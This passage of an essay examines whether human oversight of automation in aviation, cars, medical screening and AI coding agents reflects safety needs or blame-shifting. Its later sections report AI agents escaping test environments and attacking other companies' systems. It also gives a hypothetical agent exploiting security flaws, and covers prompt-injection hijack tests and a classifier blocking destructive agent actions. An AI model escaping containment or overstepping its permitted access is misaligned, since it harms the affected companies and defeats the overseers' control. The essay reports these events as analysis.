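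After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive said pilots had not "completely" followed the procedures. But the Ethiopian crew had switched off the motor that was moving the nose down, as Boeing advised, and then could not correct the aircraft's position by hand. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Later that year it accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in Ethiopia.

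Blaming the pilots was harder here. Two crews had met the same fault within five months, so individual incompetence was an unlikely explanation. Investigators also recovered the flight recorders quickly, whereas those from Air France 447 lay on the ocean floor for nearly two years. The first crew, like the operators of the Therac-25 radiation machine, had no way of knowing what the software was doing.

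Pilots helped Boeing even before the fatal crashes, because it could justify a design for MCAS that relied on one sensor by counting on them to correct a fault. A manufacturer may therefore gain more from pilots when regulators approve a design than when courts divide the blame. Kahn and colleagues, who compare how Boeing and Airbus design their cockpits, warn that a poor interface can mislead even highly trained pilots, so relying on pilots as a backup has limits.

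The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. Bloomberg reported that an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat had worked out what to do. One such rescue cannot justify a third pilot on every flight, but it is awkward for the 1981 task force because it shows that the unions' argument for an extra person had some merit.

### When pilots must obey the machine

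On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were flying towards each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the cargo crew followed its system's, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

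Guidance had been inconsistent on whether pilots should follow the automatic warning or the controller when the two conflicted. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency, made clear that pilots must follow the warning. While they do so, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

This is strong evidence against the idea that aviation keeps humans in charge mainly to have someone to blame. Regulators gave the machine priority over a human because it was better at this task. The two systems coordinate within seconds, while the controller cannot see what they have advised. Regulators also removed the controller's responsibility along with the authority, the reverse of a moral crumple zone.

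Even after the change, a pilot still usually flies the manoeuvre, although some newer Airbus aircraft can do it automatically. As with Patriot, a clear rule came only after people had died. Regulators had not acted on the first warning, in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller instead of the machine. About 100 people were injured.

Überlingen also bears on the proposal for one pilot in cruise. Two controllers were on duty that night, but one was resting in another room, as was usual when traffic was light. Maintenance work had disabled part of the warning system and the main telephone lines. The remaining controller was busy with a delayed flight at another screen, and nobody else was there to notice the mistake.

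### How often pilots save a flight

Accident reports record pilots' failures much better than their successes. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to correct this in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). They cite cockpit observations in which pilots dealt with an equipment malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) cites an FAA figure that only about one flight in ten follows the plan the crew first programmed into the computer.

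Both figures show that pilots do more than watch, but neither measures how many disasters they prevented or how much the second pilot contributed. Many malfunctions are minor, and most changes of plan are routine responses to weather or traffic. ALPA cites studies in which two pilots kept to the flight path more accurately than one. These studies are more relevant, although a single pilot is at a disadvantage in existing cockpits because they are designed for two.

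Comparing the same failures with one pilot, two pilots and automation alone would give a better estimate. The EASA experiments began this work on a small scale. Until someone does it for a wide range of failures, the case for the second pilot rests on the weaknesses that Rutten and colleagues identified rather than on a measured number of lives saved.

### Jobs, trust and the regulator's own position

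Job protection clearly influenced crew sizes in the past. The fourth crew member on early jets and the third on the 737 are hard to explain otherwise. Unions still say openly that jobs are at stake. *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign by the International Transport Workers' Federation, calls smaller crews "the leading edge of automation-driven de-staffing across aviation".

That does not make their safety arguments insincere. Unlike radiologists and most other people who supervise machines, pilots are in danger themselves when something goes wrong. The 1981 task force thought it was wrong to attribute the unions' position solely to jobs or the airlines' solely to profit. It also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. The researchers in the European case based their conclusion on evidence about sleep, illness and unchecked mistakes, which would matter even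 if no pilot's job were at risk.

Regulators also have careers to protect. An official who allows one pilot in cruise will be blamed for any crash that follows and get little credit for the savings. The 1948 rule on flight engineers suggests that such worries can shape policy. Fear of blame may make EASA more cautious, but the agency spent years studying the manufacturers' proposal, which it would have had little reason to do if avoiding blame were its only concern.

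Passengers' preferences may be airlines' strongest selfish reason for keeping two pilots. ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* cites a poll in which 80% of people wanted two pilots working together in the cockpit. An airline that kept the second pilot to reassure nervous customers would be protecting itself from lost business rather than from lawsuits. But people tell pollsters they want many things they won't pay for. A cheaper ticket might persuade some passengers to accept one pilot during cruise, though no airline can yet offer that choice.

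## Cars and medical diagnosis: what happened when liability moved

Airlines can shift little liability onto their pilots, but a carmaker can leave much of it with customers who supervise its software. With driverless taxis and a few medical tests, a company bears that liability instead. Comparing these arrangements comes closest to directly testing the liability explanation, although companies also choose which systems to run without supervision.

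### Uber and its test driver

Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Once it judged a collision imminent, it delayed braking for a second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. After that second, it was designed to use emergency braking only if this could prevent the crash, not if it would only make the crash less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which might have saved her.

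The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards a phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, so the job was possible, but Uber had made it harder. Each car carried two operators until autumn 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. Supervisors rarely checked the cameras pointed at operators, although their few checks had caught 18 people breaking the phone policy within a year.

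The criminal case ended very differently for the operator than for the company. Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another county, reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found no basis for charging the company and gave no reasons. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez, the operator, received three years' supervised probation. Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting only one person in the car.

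Uber's conduct suggests that it wanted more test cars rather than a scapegoat. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second operator, monitored operators' attention live and let the software brake hard in emergencies. Its civil liability as the operators' employer had not been enough to make it take these steps before someone died.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the last second

Engineers grade driving automation by level. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, at Level 3 the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over, and at Level 4 the car needs no driver within set limits. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, but in a 2016 video, quoted in Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". The footage was staged, which suggests that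 the car still needed its driver, although the statement taken literally supports the liability explanation.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later investigated sixteen crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) states that, on average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. People often repeat this as a finding about every crash. Futurism wrote that the finding cast doubt on crash reports that seemed to clear Autopilot, and critics suspected Tesla of switching the system off so it could blame the driver.

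There is good evidence against that suspicion. Tesla's published statistics count any crash in which Autopilot switched off within five seconds of impact, according to the method quoted in InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*. Federal reporting rules cover the 30 seconds before impact, as The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* explains. A late switch-off would also make little difference to the driver's legal position, because the driver had to supervise throughout. NHTSA did not say why Autopilot switched off, but some drivers may have braked or steered at the last moment.

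A more serious problem with Tesla's statistics is that the company mostly learns about crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

The sixteen crashes are better evidence about the quality of oversight. Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, every driver's hands were on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the eleven cars gave no warning about the driver's attention until the final minute. These drivers had passed Tesla's test of attention without supervising the car effectively.

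NHTSA's wider review found the same problem. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with usable timings, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash. The regulator called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with software that had few limits on its use. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched off its own steering if they persisted, which discouraged them from staying involved in the driving. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot. The review could not reliably establish how often cars using Autopilot crash, so it does not show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it.

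### What a driver was worth to Tesla in court

In April 2019 George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School.

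Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. If the compensation is Tesla's 33% share, the whole loss came to about $129 million, and the driver McGee's share of the fault spared Tesla roughly $86 million. The punitive damages more than cancelled this saving and brought Tesla's total bill to nearly twice the entire loss, so sharing the fault with the driver gave Tesla little protection in this case.

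The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check the driver's attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal reply, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. They say no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that such verdicts discourage useful technology.

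Their argument about the accelerator is strong. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a similar finding about a death in Texas. But Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already used a camera to monitor the driver and worked only on mapped highways. Without Autopilot, McGee might still have reached for the phone, though he would have had less reason to rely on the car.

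In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

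### Mercedes accepts responsibility

Mercedes's Drive Pilot was a Level 3 system, so drivers could take their eyes off the road. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while active. Critics such as the engineer Philip Koopman doubted that this added much to a manufacturer's ordinary liability for defective products. The driver also had to take over within ten seconds of a takeover alert.

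Mercedes accepted this responsibility only in easy conditions. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked in heavy traffic on certain freeways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather. It reached American customers in late 2023. Dnistran reported its withdrawal in January 2026 in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

WardsAuto reports that the revised S-Class sold in the United States has a Level 2 system instead, while Mercedes develops a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and tests a driverless taxi in Abu Dhabi. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the withdrawal to rising costs, limited usability and supplier changes, not to a lawsuit.

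Accepting liability may still have hurt the product indirectly, by limiting it to conditions so easy that few customers found it useful. A supervised system can operate on many more roads because a human can deal with its mistakes. So the human's duty to watch returned without any change in the law, in a car that can drive itself in more places.

### What Waymo's safety drivers prevented

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, began offering the public rides without a safety driver around Phoenix in October 2020. Its liability probably changed little when the drivers left. Waymo ran the cars and developed the software, and the drivers worked for it or its contractor, so it could expect to face most claims either way.

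Waymo also published evidence of what those drivers contributed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles in Arizona, nearly all with a trained driver at the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over, and found another 29. By this estimate, the drivers prevented 62% of the contacts, a better catch rate than the programmers and laboratory overseers achieved in experiments.

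Yet they prevented only one contact every 210,000 miles. Suppose a driver costs $25 an hour and the car averages 25 mph. The driver then costs a dollar a mile, or $210,000 for each contact prevented, and most of the contacts would have been minor. A company that paid for all its crashes could therefore save money by removing the driver. This calculation relies on Waymo's own simulations and leaves out rare fatal crashes, which can stop a whole programme, as Uber found.

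Later insurance data support Waymo's judgement. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. But these data were collected after Waymo removed the drivers, so it could not have relied on them when deciding to do so.

A company can be willing to take responsibility for its cars before they are ready. Cruise, owned by General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023, one struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

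### Tesla's employees and Tesla's customers

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced in January 2026 that cars there were running without monitors. The change was gradual, and it was August before *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported signs that the whole Austin fleet was operating without them. The fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

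Meanwhile Tesla still required customers to supervise the "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software in their own cars. The liability model predicts this difference because a monitor is a paid employee, whereas a customer works unpaid and, as someone outside the company, may be assigned two-thirds of the fault, as McGee was.

But a taxi fleet also has an easier job, because Tesla chooses where its taxis go and can send staff to help them, while customers take their cars almost anywhere. Permit rules can also keep a person in the driver's seat, as they did in 2025 in Tesla's California ride service, where the company had no permit to carry passengers without a driver. To isolate the effect of liability, we would need to compare the same software on the same streets, in a customer's car and in a taxi.

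### Britain's immunity for the person in the car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts criminal responsibility away from the "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is able to take over. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, prosecutors cannot charge this person with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user must still take over when the car signals them to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A company, usually the manufacturer, is accountable to the regulator for how the car drives, and hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime.

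Compensation follows a separate law from 2018. The insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The Act gives users immunity only in cars the government has authorised. The government may authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, and the Act's safety principles must aim for cars to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. A manufacturer therefore cannot offer its customers immunity while relying on them to catch the software's mistakes.

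The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how carmakers will respond. Some may prefer to keep selling supervised cars, which leave more responsibility with the driver.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Most diagnostic software leaves the decision to a doctor. An exception is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye test whose maker carries malpractice insurance. It checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, without a clinician interpreting them first, and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

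The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 after a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87% of the patients who needed a referral and cleared 91% of those who did not. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has since taken the position that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses.

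IDx-DR is meant for clinics that have no eye specialist. A family doctor usually cannot read a retinal photograph well enough to correct the software, so requiring that doctor's approval would add only nominal oversight. Requiring a specialist's approval would defeat the purpose. IDx-DR mainly made a test available where there had been none, rather than replacing a capable overseer, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen in a setting such as a radiology department.

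Liability can follow from a system's reliability, but it can also make the system more reliable. The trial of IDx-DR came before the software went on sale, which suggests that reliability came first. But the maker had designed it to work alone from the start, and expecting to answer for mistakes may have encouraged the company to run a demanding trial, limit the software to one disease and send patients with unreadable photographs to a specialist.

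In Scotland, humans gave up part of the work of eye screening without any obvious shift in liability. Since the early 2010s, the national screening programme has used software to clear photographs that show no disease, while human graders examine the rest. The health service was responsible for the programme before and after the change.

### Which came first, liability or reliability

In several of these cases, the same organisation would have paid for most mistakes with or without a human.

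| System | Who would mainly pay with a human supervising | Who mainly pays without one | Evidence before the human stepped back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxis | Waymo | Waymo | Millions of supervised miles and simulations of takeovers |
| Tesla taxis | Tesla | Tesla | Mostly company mileage and crash figures |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Often the driver | Mercedes, while the system is active | Approval for limited roads and speeds |
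| IDx-DR | The doctor or clinic | The maker, for the software's errors | A clinical trial |
| Scottish eye screening | The health service | The health service | Comparisons with human graders |

Better machines and lower labour costs can explain why humans left Waymo's taxis and gave up some of the grading in Scotland, which a shift in liability cannot easily explain. Drive Pilot and IDx-DR fit the view that companies accept liability only once a system is good enough, at least for a narrow task. The evidence for the liability explanation comes mainly from supervised cars, where Tesla kept using a weak check on drivers who could take much of the blame.

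However, companies have to decide that their software is "good enough" to remove the human before they can know how often their cars kill people. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. Waymo had driven 65,000 miles without a driver by September 2020, and Tesla's million miles are also far too few. The decision therefore depends on how much legal and commercial risk a company will tolerate as well as on the software.

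Company records could help show whether a company kept a human in the car because of liability or because the system was not yet reliable. We would want to know the road and weather at each human takeover and what the car would have done otherwise, as well as when insurers agreed to cover the system, when lawyers approved it and when the human left. If the human left only after a new liability rule, years after takeovers had stopped preventing serious crashes, liability would be the better explanation. Reliability would be the better explanation if the human left as soon as takeovers stopped preventing those crashes, whatever the liability rule.

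The strongest test would still be a change in the law without a change in the software, such as courts making carmakers pay for most crashes whether or not a driver was supervising. A carmaker that needed the driver to catch errors would then keep requiring supervision and invest in better monitoring. If the *Benavides* verdict stands, carmakers' response could provide a rough version of this test.

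### Where the oversight went

Driverless taxis still have some human oversight. When a Waymo taxi encounters an ambiguous situation, it can request help from a remote worker, who answers questions or suggests a route. The worker does not steer, and the car's software can reject the suggestion. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. With more than 40 cars each, they cannot watch every journey or brake for a pedestrian.

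Remote help can also fail when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to so many dark traffic lights that their requests for confirmation overwhelmed the remote staff, and some cars stopped in the road.

Tesla's remote operators may play a larger part. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, says that federal crash reports mention them intervening five times. Crash reports don't cover journeys that end safely, so we cannot yet tell how often the operators help or how independent the taxis are.

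Much of the remaining oversight happens before or after a journey. Engineers test new software and study collisions, and regulators can demand data, suspend permits or order recalls. In late 2025 a school district in Austin reported that Waymo taxis had repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses. NHTSA investigated, and Waymo recalled the software on its whole fleet of about 3,000 cars. A safety driver might have stopped one car in time to protect a child, while the recall came after the violations but changed how every car in the fleet behaves.

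## Company policies for AI agents: approvals, contracts and insurance

Developers of AI agents often leave supervision to their customers, much as Tesla does with its driving software. An agent can send emails, change files and spend money through its user's accounts. The developer supplies the model and the customer decides what the agent may do, but the people it affects may have no contract with either of them. Developers set rules for when a human should check the agent's work, but users often decide that checking isn't worth their time.

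### What developers require of their customers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include credit, employment, housing, insurance, medicine and migration. OpenAI does not define "review", so a quick glance might count. Customers who break the rules can lose access to OpenAI's models.

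When a customer uses Claude for recommendations in fields such as law, medicine, credit or insurance, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" each one before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and "remains responsible" for the result. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

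This is close to what a rule based on principle would require. But it costs Anthropic almost nothing, because the customer pays the reviewer. The strict wording may even protect Anthropic better than a vague rule would, since a customer whose reviewer approves output without checking it has broken the policy. The rule's strictness is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's reasons for writing it.

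Anthropic says it monitors customers for violations, but it can see only part of what they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that a customer may review an agent's work where Anthropic cannot see it. For the same reason, Anthropic would often be unable to tell when a customer had skipped the review. The rule may persuade conscientious customers to hire a reviewer. For other customers, it will matter mainly after a mistake, when the developer and the customer dispute who should have caught it.

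The rules on dangerous machinery are better evidence of a concern for safety, because they require automatic limits, which would be no use to a company that only wanted someone to blame. If Claude controls such equipment, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and something other than the model must enforce limits on its speed, force or temperature.

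These policies bind only the companies and people who accept them. If a clinic harmed a patient by following Claude's advice, the patient could still try to sue Anthropic, and Anthropic could reply that the clinic had ignored the review rule. It is unclear how far that defence would protect Anthropic, because few courts have had to divide blame for an agent's mistakes between its developer and its deployer.

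### Air Canada and its chatbot

Courts have found it easier to decide cases in which a company tries to blame its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630 Canadian dollars. The airline refused him a refund because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

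In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page that the chatbot had linked to. This would have made the passenger responsible for overseeing the airline's software. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

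Air Canada would probably have been liable if an employee had given the same advice. In the liability model, its share of the loss is therefore about the same with or without a human, so paying someone to approve the chatbot's answers makes sense only if that person corrects enough of them. Preventing claims of $812 would save too little to employ many people for this. When Moffatt complained, the airline admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so that it could update the software.

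Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its chatbot told a customer and not for what its agent did with the customer's money.

### From silent cover to AI exclusions

A company that cannot pass a loss to its customers may still pass it to an insurer. Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for losses involving AI as they would for any others. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*), after "silent cyber". Some twenty years ago, insurers discovered that ordinary policies covered hacking losses nobody had priced, and they responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

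Insurers have begun to exclude some AI risks from liability policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a company's products or completed work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. She expected insurers to adopt them soon, but regulators' permission does not show how many policies contain them.

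Insurers have good reason to worry, because one AI error can lead to thousands of identical claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes an entire run of defective products.

Cyber insurers have moved more cautiously. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report of 27 August reprinted by Claims Journal, drew on eight executives and several analysts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct instructions, though no one reported any damage. Most insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policy would still cover a conventional cyber incident caused by AI.

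Losses without an attacker are difficult for cyber insurance. Suppose a company lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes private data. The company gave the agent its access, so nobody has broken in. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. Insurers are also discussing exclusions for cases where the failure of a single model harms many customers at once.

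Companies such as Armilla AI and Munich Re sell separate cover for problems such as a model that performs badly or makes things up. But *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report that found most of insurers' exposure to agents is still in policies never designed for them. The same month, a think tank warned brokers not to assume that a policy covers AI if the policy doesn't mention it (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

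Insurers themselves are reluctant to say which policy would cover an AI-related loss. In September, AXA XL published a report on four kinds of loss, including payment fraud using a faked voice or video and an outage at an AI supplier. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that the report did not state which policy would pay for each.

### Would an insurer pay only if a human had approved?

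If an insurer covered an agent's mistakes only when a person had approved the action, companies would have a direct financial reason to keep a person in that role. Public descriptions of the ISO exclusions and the revised cyber policies mention no such condition, but insurers can still set one in individual policies or ask about a company's controls before selling it coverage. Some crime policies already set a similar condition for payment fraud, paying only if an employee first confirmed a change of bank details by another route, such as a phone call.

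The liability model shows how much the exact condition would matter. Suppose again that the expected loss is $100 per decision, and that a company bears 10% of the loss with insurance and 90% without it. The last two columns show what a human is worth to the company before wages, ignoring any difference in premiums.

| Insurance | Company's share without a human | Company's share with a human | Value of a human who catches no errors | Value of a human who catches half |
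|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers AI losses either way | 10% | 10% | $0 | $5 |
| Excludes AI losses either way | 90% | 90% | $0 | $45 |
| Covers AI losses only if a human approved | 90% | 10% | $80 | $85 |

If an insurance exclusion applies whether or not a person approved the agent's action, the company has a strong reason to employ a reviewer, but only a capable one. If cover depends only on approval, the company gains $80 from a reviewer's signature and just $5 more from making the reviewer competent. That would encourage nominal oversight more strongly than most of the legal rules do.

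The insurer would lose money on such a policy, though, because it would pay for every error the useless reviewers let through. So it has a reason to ask for evidence that the review works, and it can ask before anyone is harmed, whereas a court usually gets involved afterwards. Insurers currently have few past claims to show them what works. Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND told Reuters that the AI industry itself was still discovering which security controls it needs to contain its agents.

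Human approval might also help a company avoid an exclusion. The broadest ISO exclusion applies to injuries "arising out of" generative AI. If an engineer approves a design that an AI drafted and the product hurts someone, the company could argue that the injury arose out of the engineer's decision. The insurer would reply that the AI was still a cause, and American courts often read "arising out of" broadly. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. If companies start winning these disputes by pointing to an employee's approval, human approval will become more valuable whether or not it catches errors.

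### What users do when an agent asks for permission

The best data on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve each action that might change something, although they could turn these requests off.

In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that people stop approving each step as they gain experience and instead watch the agent and intervene. This would be a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

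That interpretation is plausible but generous. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so many interruptions had little to do with safety. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

The study also covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% of the actions appeared to involve a human in some way, which is a much looser standard than requiring approval before the agent acts. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. These figures are rough, since Claude classified the actions and could see only part of each customer's system.

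By the summer, many users had stopped reading the requests or had found ways to avoid them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these figures:

- Users approved 97% of requests to carry out an individual action. When Claude presented a whole plan, they rejected 39%.
- A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.
- Almost half of the people using the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything.

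Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The contrast with plans is more informative, because it suggests that people are willing to use their judgement on a decision they understand and care about, but much less willing to use it on their fiftieth line of code that day.

### Anthropic replaces the user's approval

On 14 August Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans. A separate classifier program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's own. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude goes back to asking for approval. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

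To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, each tester saw one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, as Hawley's account of vigilance would predict.

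The testers were working on someone else's code and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own company's data might do better. But they would have to do much better to change the result. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

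Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode, but the classifier had little to prevent, because fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with no checks.

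Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but points out that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The change counts against the idea that Anthropic kept approval requests mainly to shift blame. A user who has clicked "approve" is easier to hold responsible than one who was never asked, so a company that wanted to shift blame would have kept the click, however badly it worked. Anthropic instead took responsibility for a check that had been the user's, and critics will blame Anthropic if its classifier fails to block a disastrous action.

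However, Anthropic may not have given up much legal protection. The customer still chooses the mode and what the agent can access, and the rules on high-risk recommendations still make a human reviewer responsible. Anthropic also gains commercially when agents work for hours without stopping. It reports that business customers in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although keener users may be more likely to choose auto mode.

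It also deserves a little less credit than it first seems to for admitting that approval requests are weak, because the admission helped promote their replacement.

Companies that use auto mode have generally kept human review but moved it to a later stage. At Adobe and at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work alone and engineers review the finished code. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to switch off the checks entirely. Anthropic chose these customers as success stories, so they don't show what companies typically do.

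### Nine seconds at PocketOS

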